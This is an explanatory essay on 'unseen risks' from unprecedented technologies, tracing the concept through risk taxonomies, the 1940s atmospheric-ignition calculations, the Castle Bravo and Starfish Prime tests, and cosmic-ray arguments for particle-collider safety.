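# Unseen risks from unprecedented technologies: how a small group could cause a global catastrophe without knowing the danger

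## What is an unseen risk, and how does it differ from an accident?

An unseen risk is a danger that relatively few people can trigger while substantially unaware of the harm their work could do. The idea comes from research on global catastrophe, meaning severe worldwide damage, up to and including human extinction. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the term this meaning in their 2020 paper *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. They thought unseen risks most plausible where people develop unprecedented technologies, and suggested advanced artificial intelligence, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and high-energy physics experiments as possible sources. None of these has caused a global catastrophe, so most of what anyone can say about unseen risks comes from smaller harms, suspected dangers that turned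 out to be absent, and argument.

### Six kinds of human-caused risk

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2020) classify risks by how they begin. People notice which activities help them and do more of those, and they tend to avoid and discourage activities that hurt them. Anything that harms a great many people must have got past this avoidance, which is part of prevention, the first of the scheme's three layers of defence (the others are response and resilience). An asteroid gets past because nobody's behaviour produced it. For human-caused risks, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask how many people it takes to trigger the harm, and what those people knew and wanted.

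| | Harm unforeseen | Harm foreseen but not intended | Harm intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few people** | Unseen risk | Accident risk | Malicious risk |
| **Many people** | Latent risk | Commons risk | Conflict risk |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put the rough line between few and many at around one hundred thousand or one million people, so a laboratory with ten thousand staff would count as few. They expect cases near the line to have properties of both classes. They don't think this matters much, because most plausible risks are far from the line, requiring either just one person, company or military unit, or the population of a major power or even the whole world.

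The three researchers treat knowledge and intention as one scale, with ignorance at one end, intent at the other, and knowledge without intent in between. The two are strictly separate, but a person can hardly intend a harm without knowing it is possible.

If a physics experiment destroyed the planet through a process its designers had never suspected, the risk would have been unseen. If an engineered pathogen escapes from a laboratory despite precautions, the risk is an accident risk, because somebody foresaw an escape and tried to prevent it. If terrorists release the same pathogen on purpose, the risk is malicious, whether they hoped to kill everyone or only a great many people.

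When many people take part in causing a catastrophe, we need to explain why so many would keep doing something ruinous. In a commons risk, they know about the damage but carry on because they fail to coordinate. Global warming is the standard example. In a conflict risk, such as a war, they intend harm, usually as a means to some other end. In a latent risk, they carry on because they do not know about the damage.

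Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a well-documented latent risk. Manufacturers introduced these synthetic gases in the 1930s and valued them because they reacted with almost nothing. Richard Benedick, a former American ozone negotiator, wrote in 2001 that for decades no one suspected them of any harm. Then the British scientist James Lovelock used an extremely sensitive detector he had invented to measure one of them, CCl3F, in the open air. The gas has no known natural source, and the atmosphere held roughly as much of it as industry had ever made. The chemist Sherwood Rowland said in his Nobel lecture that his own work started from this finding. If nearly all of the gas was still there, nothing in the lower atmosphere was breaking it down, but Rowland told Times Higher Education that "as chemists we knew that they would react eventually."

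In the upper stratosphere, intense ultraviolet light splits the molecules and frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from that light. Rowland and Mario Molina published their warning in 1974. A year later, the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan warned of a second unsuspected effect: CFCs were also powerful greenhouse gases. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) discusses both effects. Critics attacked the ozone hypothesis fiercely, but governments eventually agreed to phase out the gases under the Montreal Protocol.

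For so many people to stay ignorant for so long, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reason, the damage has to be indirect or delayed. With CFCs it was both. The case also changed class partway through. Anyone who went on making the gases after the warning had spread was no longer acting in ignorance, and what remained was the problem of getting many parties to stop together, which is a commons risk. (The vocabulary is not uniform across the field. In *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper on catastrophic climate change, a latent risk is one that lies dormant until conditions change, whatever anybody knows about it.)

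### The difference from an accident

An unseen risk differs from an accident in what the group could have done beforehand. The group could be the same size in both cases, and its motives just as innocent. In everyday speech, an unseen risk that came true would also be called an accident, because nobody meant it to happen.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call something an accident risk only if someone foresaw the possibility and people had some understanding of how it would unfold. Specific precautions require both. A laboratory that knows a pathogen might escape can install equipment that fails safely, drill its staff in routines, insure against the damage, or switch to a safer alternative. A group that does not know the danger cannot take these precautions. General caution gives some protection against both accidents and unseen risks, but beyond that, a group facing an unseen risk depends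 on someone discovering the danger before it causes harm.

### Why new technology is the likeliest source

If an old and common activity allowed a few people to devastate the world, someone would probably have done so by now, or would at least have caused enough damage on a smaller scale to deter others. People can avoid a harm only after they recognise it, and the harms of an untried activity have had no time to appear. With most new products, people learn of a danger when it harms the first few victims, and they change or withdraw the product after damage that society can survive. Society can't rely on learning this way when the first instance of harm could be global.

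Commercial novelty is not enough, though. A new bicycle design contains nothing new to nature. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom judged the chance of accidental devastation from an invention to be negligible in most cases, but thought it could become significant when a technology disturbs nature in a novel way or creates historically unprecedented conditions.

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief by seven researchers including Cotton-Barratt and Bostrom, explains how the lack of precedent makes decisions harder. Nobody can use historical frequencies to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event, so every estimate is partly speculation. Nor can anyone learn to handle such an event by trial and error. Risks tend to get attention only after something similar has happened. Development may also be faster than politicians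 expect. For example, the bombing of Hiroshima came six years after Einstein's first warning letter to President Roosevelt.

The seven researchers also argued that in an ordinary market, a few speculators can put a price on an unprecedented event by betting on their own judgement. But protection against a global catastrophe is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, so the parties have to agree on what it is worth without a past event to guide them.

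The brief covers four technologies: synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing and artificial general intelligence. By the later classification, many of its scenarios are not unseen risks. Terrorists who build a pathogen create a malicious risk, and countries in an arms race head towards conflict. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, comes closer to an unseen risk. The researchers imagined a single country spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere to cool the Earth, with consequences that scientists poorly understand. But they listed drought, acid rain and ozone depletion among those consequences, so they had foreseen these side effects. The brief is better evidence for the general difficulty than for any particular hidden danger.

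In a more recent review, *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) go further, concluding that technologies nobody has yet developed are plausibly the greatest direct risk of human extinction. They reason that some of the most destructive technologies appeared only recently in human history and that science will probably keep advancing. This conclusion is an extrapolation, and it covers weapons as well as mistakes. It is also not independent support, because ÓhÉigeartaigh was another of the brief's seven authors, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the brief for their own claim about new technology. The three documents are therefore closer to the settled opinion of one group of researchers than to three separate findings.

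### Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerability

An unseen risk is easily confused with a Type-0 vulnerability, a concept from Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing what it holds. A Type-0 vulnerability exists when a technology conceals a danger so grave that discovering the technology leads, unless something unusual intervenes, to what he calls "inadvertent civilizational devastation." He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Nobody needs to intend harm; normally responsible people give the technology an ordinary amount of scrutiny and go ahead.

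Bostrom uses "inadvertent" in a narrow sense. The disaster must be unintended, and it must result from bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate. The key actors would have proceeded even if they had been able to act together, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the costs. His clearest example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet by converting ordinary matter into another form, strange matter.

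That experiment would also be an unseen risk, but it is easy to find cases that meet only one of the two definitions. Bostrom's definition of a Type-0 vulnerability concerns what happens by default once a technology exists, while the definition of an unseen risk concerns how many people act and what they know. An experiment with a hidden one-in-a-thousand chance of ending civilisation is an unseen risk but not a Type-0 vulnerability, because by default nothing happens. A cheap chemical that billions of people use, and that unexpectedly ruins the atmosphere decades later, could meet Bostrom's definition. In the 2020 scheme it would be a latent risk, because far too many people are involved for it to be an unseen one. A laboratory might also vaguely suspect a danger but continue while a rival is close behind. Bostrom would exclude this case if the rivalry drove the decision, but Cotton-Barratt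 and colleagues could still count it as an unseen risk, depending on how vague the suspicion was.

### How a danger can have a name and still be unseen

It is somewhat odd to give examples of unseen risks. Physicists have published analyses of whether an accelerator could produce strange matter, so someone has clearly thought of that possibility. If the term covered only dangers that no one had ever thought of, there could be no examples until one of them struck.

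Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write in a short note that lack of foresight comes in degrees. A case has many of the relevant features of an unseen risk if the people carrying out the activity are substantially unaware of the danger, even if they suspect it or others know about it. The test therefore applies to the actors rather than to humanity as a whole. It can also cover people who foresee an outcome in general terms but do not know what would cause it, which is why the three researchers can use a hypothetical AI system as an example.

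This answer works, but it leaves the boundary with accident risk vague because "substantially" has no threshold. A reasonable way to classify a doubtful case is to return to the conditions for an accident and ask whether the group understood the danger well enough to design a safeguard against it. A researcher who felt uneasy but had no idea of the mechanism did not understand it well enough, so that case would be an unseen risk.

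The note also groups together quite different states of ignorance. The risk analyst Terje Aven separated them in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (2015). He defined "black swans" as extreme events that are surprising relative to someone's knowledge or beliefs, and distinguished three kinds: events unknown to everyone, events that others know about but "we" do not, and events that people have considered and judged too improbable to worry about.

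The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), prepared with Aven's help, turned the distinction into guidance for offshore work. Its first case is a risk unknown to all of science, as a new type of virus might be. It illustrates the other two with a man called John, who drinks poison from a container that normally holds water. In one version, John has barely thought about the risk, although other people know it exists. In the other, analysts have considered which poisons might get into the container and ruled one out on physical grounds, but John drinks that poison because conditions on the day differ from those they assumed.

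Real cases of all three exist, though on a smaller scale than a global catastrophe. According to Benedick, for decades nobody imagined that CFCs were a threat. But the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) says some people may argue that important clues before 1974 went unnoticed. The danger of asbestos was for a long time known mainly to outsiders. The agency dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898, but most of the people who handled asbestos had never heard it, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues can fairly use asbestos as an example of a latent risk.

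Experts can consider a danger and wrongly dismiss it, as they did with natural gas. Until about 1960, according to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, specialists accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported this view, but they used too little gas. Later trials with larger volumes showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode in the open.

Dismissed dangers are the least clear case of unseen risk. People who consider a possible harm and reject it in good faith can reasonably be counted as substantially unaware of the danger. They know of the possibility but do not know that the harm is real, so they take no more precautions than people who never thought of it. People who accept a rare event whose odds they know well do understand the danger. For example, engineers who design an offshore platform to survive all but the most extreme waves know that such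 a wave could arrive and have accepted that risk.

Aven separated the three kinds of surprise because they call for different measures. If outsiders already know of a danger, they need a way to warn the people in charge. If nobody has imagined it, someone has to search without knowing what to look for. If experts have dismissed it, people willing to suppose that the experts were wrong need to re-examine the reasoning. In the case of natural gas, a bigger experiment exposed the error. When the danger is to the whole planet, a bigger experiment may cause the catastrophe, so they have to check the reasoning on paper.

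## What did the makers of nuclear weapons foresee, and what surprised them?

In 1942, one of the physicists designing the first atomic bomb suggested that it might set the atmosphere on fire. Nobody could safely test this, so his colleagues worked through the physics on paper and correctly concluded that it would not happen. Over the next twenty years, the results of some tests did surprise American weapons scientists. One hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force, and a test in space left a belt of radiation that damaged satellites.

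### Teller's worry

*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) publishes the transcript of a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory. Bethe recalled that about eight physicists met at Berkeley in 1942 to discuss atomic weapons. They were considering whether an atomic bomb could heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Edward Teller then asked whether the bomb could start fusion in the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei can also fuse and release energy. If the bomb started this reaction, the energy might heat the neighbouring air enough to continue it, and it might spread around the planet.

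Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became head of Los Alamos, took a train to discuss the danger with his superior, Arthur Compton. The two men talked at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan. By Compton's later account, which Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, summarise, they concluded that they needed further experiments. (The journey took place in July 1943 according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, but Bethe remembered it as 1942, and Wiescher and Langanke also give that year.)

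Meanwhile Bethe calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other, and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". By his account, Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned. In a 1982 interview, Bethe said he had never believed in the danger and that Teller's calculations contained unjustified assumptions. Bethe was recalling this decades after events had proved him right, so he may have made the matter sound more settled than it felt in 1942.

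### Why the fire goes out

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the fullest surviving version of the argument in August 1946, in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. Wherever they were unsure of a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger, then checked whether fusion could spread through the air. It can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses.

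They started with the gain. Nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so two of them fuse only if they collide fast enough to overcome the repulsion or, less often, tunnel through it, as quantum mechanics allows. For each nitrogen nucleus, fusion releases energy at a rate of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,N\,\langle \sigma v \rangle\,Q$$

Here *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume, *v* is the speed at which two of them approach each other, and *Q* is the energy released by one fusion. The cross section, *σ*, is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. The angle brackets mean an average over the speeds of the nuclei at a given temperature, and the factor of a half avoids counting each collision twice.

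Nobody had measured *σ* for nitrogen, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller used the full geometrical size of the nuclei, as if every sufficiently energetic collision ended in fusion. For *Q* they used 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). Complete fusion into a single silicon nucleus would release more, but they set it aside because it is rare and because its gamma rays would not help the fire spread. The other outcomes release less, but they assumed that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV.

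The energy loss comes mainly from electrons, which have broken free of their atoms in air this hot. The fast nuclei that fusion produces share their energy with other nuclei and, more slowly, with the electrons. When an electron swerves near a nucleus, it gives off X-rays, and because air is transparent to them, their energy escapes from the hot region. The electrons therefore stay cooler than the nuclei. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller worked out the temperature at which the electrons would radiate energy as fast as they received it, and used this to calculate the total loss.

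They called the ratio of energy loss to energy gain the "safety factor". When it is above 1, the air cools and the reaction stops. The factor stayed above 1 at every temperature they considered, but it shrank as the temperature rose. At low temperatures, almost no nuclei overcome their repulsion and fuse, so the air loses energy to radiation much faster than it gains energy from fusion. As the air gets hotter, many more nuclei fuse, and the gain from fusion rises much faster than the loss to radiation. The safety factor fell to about 1.6 at a little over 10 MeV, which corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees.

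In their report's abstract, which Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* reproduces, the three physicists called this fall the "only disquieting feature". At a factor of 1.6, energy gain would equal loss if fusion released energy only 60 per cent faster than they had assumed. They believed their assumed rate was already too high, but they had no measurements to confirm this and asked for better data.

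One further reason for their confidence was that no bomb could heat enough air to such a temperature. An energetic alpha particle travels about 57 metres through air, so a much smaller fireball would lose its energy as these particles escaped. Heating a sphere of air of that radius to 10 MeV would take the energy from the complete fission of about a million kilograms of bomb material, and at most about 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air in this way. The first atomic bomb fell short by a factor of about 100 million.

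The other reason was an additional energy loss involving the scattering effect for which Compton had won the Nobel Prize. Most X-rays escape a small fireball without hitting anything, but in a larger one many collide with hot electrons and, on average, take energy from them. A growing fire would therefore lose energy faster, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller expected this to quench the fire within a few hundred metres.

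They were less confident in their closing remarks than in their abstract. They allowed for a remote chance that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and added that even a fire that died out after a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. They called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was poor.

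### A simpler argument from the stars

Bethe (1946) had given the public a different argument a few months earlier, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A bomb contains much more inert material than nuclear fuel, and this material absorbs heat, so the surrounding air or water reaches only about a million degrees. He put the centre of an ordinary star at about 20 million degrees. The elements common in air and water are also common in stars, and even there they react so slowly that the carbon in the sun would take several million years to burn up.

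A star can sustain such a slow reaction because its radiation takes so long to escape, but a small volume of hot water would quickly lose its heat to the surrounding water. Bethe calculated that even at 20 million degrees, the hot water would lose at least $10^{26}$ times as much energy as the most likely reactions would produce.

This number is consistent with a safety factor of 1.6 because the two apply to very different conditions. Bethe considered the temperatures a bomb might produce in its surroundings, and somewhat higher ones. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller asked whether the air could burn at any temperature, and their safety margin became small only in air about a hundred thousand times hotter than Bethe expected. If Bethe's temperature estimate is right, the factor of 1.6 gives little reason to worry.

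His argument also depends less on unknown physics. Bethe wrote that physicists should be very careful about extrapolating to higher energies, where they will certainly meet new phenomena. But the nuclei around a bomb have lower energies than those physicists normally used in the laboratory, and at low energies experiments had always confirmed the theory. The greatest danger he could see was a resonance, a sharp increase in the reaction rate at one particular energy. He allowed for the strongest resonance possible and still found no chain reaction.

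At about the same time, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, wrote to Bethe about a planned underwater test. Bridgman argued that even the best human minds lack the imagination to foresee what might happen far into new territory. His argument comes close to describing unseen risk, and a calculation about nitrogen cannot fully answer it, because the calculation covers only reactions that somebody has thought of. The comparison with stars is a better answer, because it also covers reactions unknown to physicists. If any reaction between these elements were fast at such temperatures, stars would already have burned the elements up or would shine much more brightly. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence, since astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars also came from theory.

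### What the physicists knew before the first test

Los Alamos exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, thirteen months before LA-602, so the report cannot be why the physicists went ahead. There is less evidence about their earlier reasoning. Bethe recalled his own 1942 calculation and "one or two very good papers" by Konopinski, and there is a reference to an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller.

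David Hawkins, the project's official historian, briefly described the early work in his 1947 technical history. The physicists assumed the highest reaction rates theoretically possible, yet even at 3 MeV, about a hundred times the temperature needed to start a deuterium bomb, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. Nautilus quotes Hawkins's conclusion that "science and common sense" ruled out ignition.

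Wiescher and Langanke are more cautious. They point out that nobody had measured how readily the nuclei fused, so at the time of Trinity nobody could call ignition impossible. Teller made a similar admission in October 1945, when he wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. But Teller was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, and this comparison helped his case.

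People's confidence that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere seems to have depended on how closely they had followed the calculations. Fermi jokingly took bets on it before the test. Bethe told Horgan that the idea never occurred to him that day, and that he worried only that the bomb would not work. James Conant, a senior administrator of wartime science, watched the test and briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited when the flash lasted longer than he expected. Compton, according to Bethe, had never seen the calculations and kept worrying.

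The missing measurements came in the 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to find out how readily nuclei such as nitrogen and oxygen fuse. For security reasons, nobody directly told the experimenters the purpose of the work. The experimenters found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed, so the three physicists had erred on the side of safety, as they intended.

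Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the question in 1975 when he warned in the *Bulletin* that a bomb might still ignite the air or the oceans. The government asked the Livermore weapons laboratory to reassess the risk. The laboratory's director, Batzel, scorned Dudley's physics in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (1975). He concluded that ignition was "completely impossible", even with bombs of unrealistically high yield (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

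A weapons laboratory was hardly a neutral judge, but two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a detailed analysis in an open journal in 1979, where anyone could check it. They also asked what would have to change for the answer to be different. The oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium as they contain, and someone would then have to set them off with a bomb of 20 million megatons. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, and the largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, released about 50.)

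### Compton's three in a million

The best-known figure for this risk comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement, and not from any of these calculations. In it, the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that calculation had put the chance slightly lower.

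The passage from Buck's article that Inside Science reproduces gives the figure as three in one million. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, and repeats that number in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a figure. He noted that LA-602 contains no estimate of the risk and no results from which anyone could derive one. A safety factor is a ratio between two rates of energy flow. It can show that the fire cannot spread if the assumptions behind it are sound, but it does not measure how likely those assumptions are to be wrong. To get a probability, the physicists would have had to estimate the chance that their argument was wrong, and there is no record that they did.

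Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, tried to solve the puzzle in 2000 by asking Bethe through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and thought it far too large. In 1976 Bethe had instead said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. There is some reason to doubt the interview itself. According to Nautilus, many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

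Kent nevertheless thought it natural to infer that Compton had said it, because a man falsely accused of gambling with humanity's future would surely have corrected the record. This is weak evidence, since Compton died in 1962 and may not have thought a Sunday supplement worth answering. The article is also inconsistent, because in another passage Buck has Compton say that he would sooner live under Nazi rule than gamble with the survival of mankind, which implies that even a chance of three in a million would be unacceptable. Whether or not Compton gave her the figure, nobody has found a calculation behind it. Even so, some AI researchers now call the estimated chance of losing control of advanced AI the "Compton constant".

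Bethe replied to Dudley in print that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." This is right as a statement about the atmosphere, because the physics either allows a fire to spread or it does not. But the people who had to decide in 1945 did not have the later measurements, and they could reasonably have asked how likely it was that the theorists had made a mistake. Bethe himself was less absolute soon after the war, when he told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time.

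### Carbon-14 and Castle Bravo

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller left out one reaction. A nuclear explosion releases an enormous number of neutrons, and some of them turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a long-lived radioactive form of carbon. Cosmic rays produce it all the time, but by the 1960s, as Wiescher and Langanke describe, weapons tests had doubled its relative concentration in the atmosphere. In Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?* (2024), Wiescher says that the Los Alamos physicists overlooked this. The omission does not weaken their conclusion, because they were studying only whether the air could catch fire, and this reaction cannot spread through it.

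An omission in the design of a hydrogen bomb did much more immediate harm. On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded the bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers expected a yield of about six megatons, within a range of roughly four to eight, but the explosion released 15 megatons. That made it a thousand times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, according to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *Experiment in Annihilation*, an account based on press reports of the time, says the explosion was too strong for the scientists' instruments to record its full effects.

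The designers had misjudged the lithium in the fuel. Natural lithium is a mixture of two isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7, and the designers expected lithium-6 to supply the energy and lithium-7 to be almost inert. But lithium-7 also reacted, and it accounted for much of the extra yield.

Radioactive debris fell on inhabited atolls to the east, and nobody had evacuated the islanders beforehand. People on Rongelap suffered burns and lost their hair, and many later developed thyroid tumours. American forces evacuated them about two days after the test. The debris also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the official danger zone. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

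The unexpected yield was only part of the cause. The commanders knew that hydrogen bombs produce fallout, and they went ahead with the test after learning that the winds were becoming less favourable. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms, applied to harm on this smaller scale, the fallout was an accident risk, because people understood it well enough to draw a danger zone. The contribution of lithium-7 is closer to an unseen risk, because the designers knew the isotope was there but did not know it would make the explosion so much larger.

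### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. There is almost no air at that height, and the Earth's magnetic field trapped many of the electrons that the explosion released. Trapped electrons spiral back and forth between the northern and southern hemispheres while drifting around the planet, forming a belt of radiation.

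Scientists knew this could happen. The physicist Nicholas Christofilos had predicted artificial belts in the 1950s, and in 1958 the United States deliberately created some by setting off three small nuclear explosions high above the South Atlantic. Those belts were weak and faded within weeks. When scientists objected to the much larger test planned for 1962, President Kennedy reassured reporters that James Van Allen, who had discovered the Earth's natural radiation belts, did not expect the test to affect the natural belts.

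The new belt was far more intense than expected, and parts of it lasted for years. Its electrons damaged the solar cells and electronics of satellites that passed through it, including Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, and the American satellites Transit 4B and TRAAC. Telstar 1, an early communications satellite, went into orbit the day after the test and failed within months from radiation damage. The explosion also produced a stronger electromagnetic pulse than the scientists had predicted, and some street lights went out in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

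The scientists had foreseen the radiation belt, unlike the reaction of lithium-7, but they badly underestimated how strong it would be and how long it would last. Their earlier test explosions, in 1958, were hundreds of times smaller than Starfish Prime and may have given them false confidence, much as small experiments once persuaded specialists that natural gas could not explode in the open air.

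### Why the ignition calculation held up better

When Konopinski, Marvin and Teller studied ignition, they wanted to rule out a disaster, so they chose the most dangerous plausible value for every uncertain quantity. The designers of the Bravo bomb used the values they thought most realistic, because they wanted to know how powerful the bomb would be. An estimate of that kind can easily turn out too low, but the people planning the test also relied on it for safety, which required an upper limit.

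The case against atmospheric ignition did not rest only on the calculated safety factor of 1.6 at the worst point. A bomb could not heat the air to anything like the temperature at which that factor applied, and stars already provided evidence of what happens at the temperatures it could reach. If the case had rested on the 1.6 alone, Bravo would be a serious objection, because scientists in the same weapons programme underestimated its yield by a factor of 2.5. The two numbers measure different things, but the worry is reasonable because both calculations depended on knowing which reactions mattered.

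Neither Bravo nor Starfish Prime came close to a global catastrophe, so people could learn from them afterward. After Bravo, the Americans greatly enlarged the danger zone for the remaining tests in the series. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

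## How do physicists argue that a particle collider will not destroy the Earth?

A particle collider accelerates atomic nuclei, or particles such as protons, to almost the speed of light and makes them crash into each other. Since the 1970s, people have repeatedly asked whether such a crash could start a process that consumes the planet. Physicists cannot safely test this by experiment, just as they could not safely test whether an atomic bomb would ignite the air. But they can look at cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting each other, planets and stars for billions of years. If collisions like those in a collider could destroy a planet, they should already have destroyed a great many. This argument is stronger against some of the feared dangers than against others.

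### A late committee at Berkeley

In 1974 the physicists Tsung-Dao Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick speculated that very dense nuclear matter might form a new state, perhaps one more stable than ordinary nuclei. Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory was then starting up the Bevalac, an accelerator intended to compress nuclei by smashing them together. Kapusta (2008), who was a graduate student there, recalls in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* the worry that a lump of the new matter would be too dense for any floor to hold and would fall to the centre of the Earth. Simple estimates suggested that if the lump also absorbed the matter around it, it could consume the planet in seconds.

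Someone raised this at a conference in 1974, but the discussion was inconclusive, and the laboratory began experiments with light nuclei. It assembled a committee only in January 1978, before an upgrade that would let it accelerate nuclei as heavy as uranium. The seven members, including Lee, agreed unanimously after a day and a half that the Bevalac would not produce dangerous matter. To grow, a lump would have to be more stable than any known nucleus and have no electric charge, because a positive charge would repel other nuclei. They also pointed out that cosmic rays of similar energy had been hitting the Moon for billions of years without producing such a lump.

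The Berkeley committee's position paper is about one page long, and the director's office could not find a copy when Kapusta asked for one. He writes that nobody took the danger very seriously, but that physicists knew too little about dense nuclear matter to rule it out. The experiments had been running for about three years when the committee met, whereas Bethe and his colleagues at Los Alamos had done their calculations before the first atomic bomb test.

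### Could a collision destroy the vacuum?

Physicists treat empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, much as water can be liquid or ice. In *How stable is our vacuum?* (1983), the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees consider what would happen if the present state, or "vacuum", is not the one with the lowest energy. A bubble of lower-energy vacuum could then form and spread at close to the speed of light. It would change the properties of the particles inside it, so no known form of matter would survive.

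For a collider to cause this, a lower-energy state must exist, and a collision must produce a bubble of it that is large enough to grow. A bubble releases energy in proportion to its volume, but its wall costs energy in proportion to its surface. If a bubble has radius *r*, releases energy *ε* per unit of volume and needs energy *σ* per unit of wall, the release exceeds the cost when

$$\tfrac{4}{3}\pi r^3 \varepsilon > 4\pi r^2 \sigma, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r > \frac{3\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

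A bubble of lower-energy vacuum would collapse if it were too small. Hut and Rees did not know whether such a state existed or how large a bubble would have to be to survive, so they compared accelerator collisions with natural ones.

The comparison has to use the right measure of energy. When a fast particle of energy *E* hits a stationary one of mass *m*, most of the energy carries the debris forward, and only about

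$$\sqrt{2Emc^2}$$

is available to create anything new. The most energetic cosmic rays have more than $10^{20}$ electronvolts. When one of them hits a stationary proton, several hundred trillion electronvolts (TeV) are available. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, was designed to reach 14 TeV by making two beams of protons collide head-on, which wastes almost no energy on forward motion.

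Hut and Rees wanted an argument that would also cover much more powerful machines. In *Vacuum Stability*, a later account, Hut writes that accelerators might pass 1,000 TeV this century, which is more than a cosmic ray can deliver by hitting the atmosphere. So he and Rees considered cosmic rays that hit each other. They calculated that about 100,000 of these collisions had taken place at 100 million TeV or more within our past light cone, the region of space and time from which something moving at the speed of light could have reached us by now. That energy is about seven million times what the LHC was designed for. A bubble from any of these collisions would probably have reached us already.

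In 1984 Hut extended the argument to heavy nuclei, and physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, later used it for their Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides nuclei of gold. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the dangers. In the revised version of their report, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, put the number of natural collisions between iron nuclei at comparable energies at about $10^{47}$. If each had a chance *q* of destroying the vacuum, one would expect $10^{47}q$ such events, and none has reached us, so *q* is unlikely to be much above $10^{-47}$. RHIC was to produce about $2\times10^{11}$ collisions in ten years, which gives

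$$2\times10^{11}\times10^{-47} = 2\times10^{-36}$$

as a limit on the total risk. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and a gold collision needs two of them. This makes the limit ten billion times weaker for gold, but it is still only $2\times10^{-26}$.

These figures treat our own survival as evidence, but Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later objected that nobody would have survived a catastrophe to observe it. Apart from that problem, the margins are so large that the cosmic-ray data could be wrong by many orders of magnitude without changing the conclusion. The argument also does not depend on a theory of the vacuum. The speed of the debris makes little difference, because a growing bubble would reach us wherever it started.

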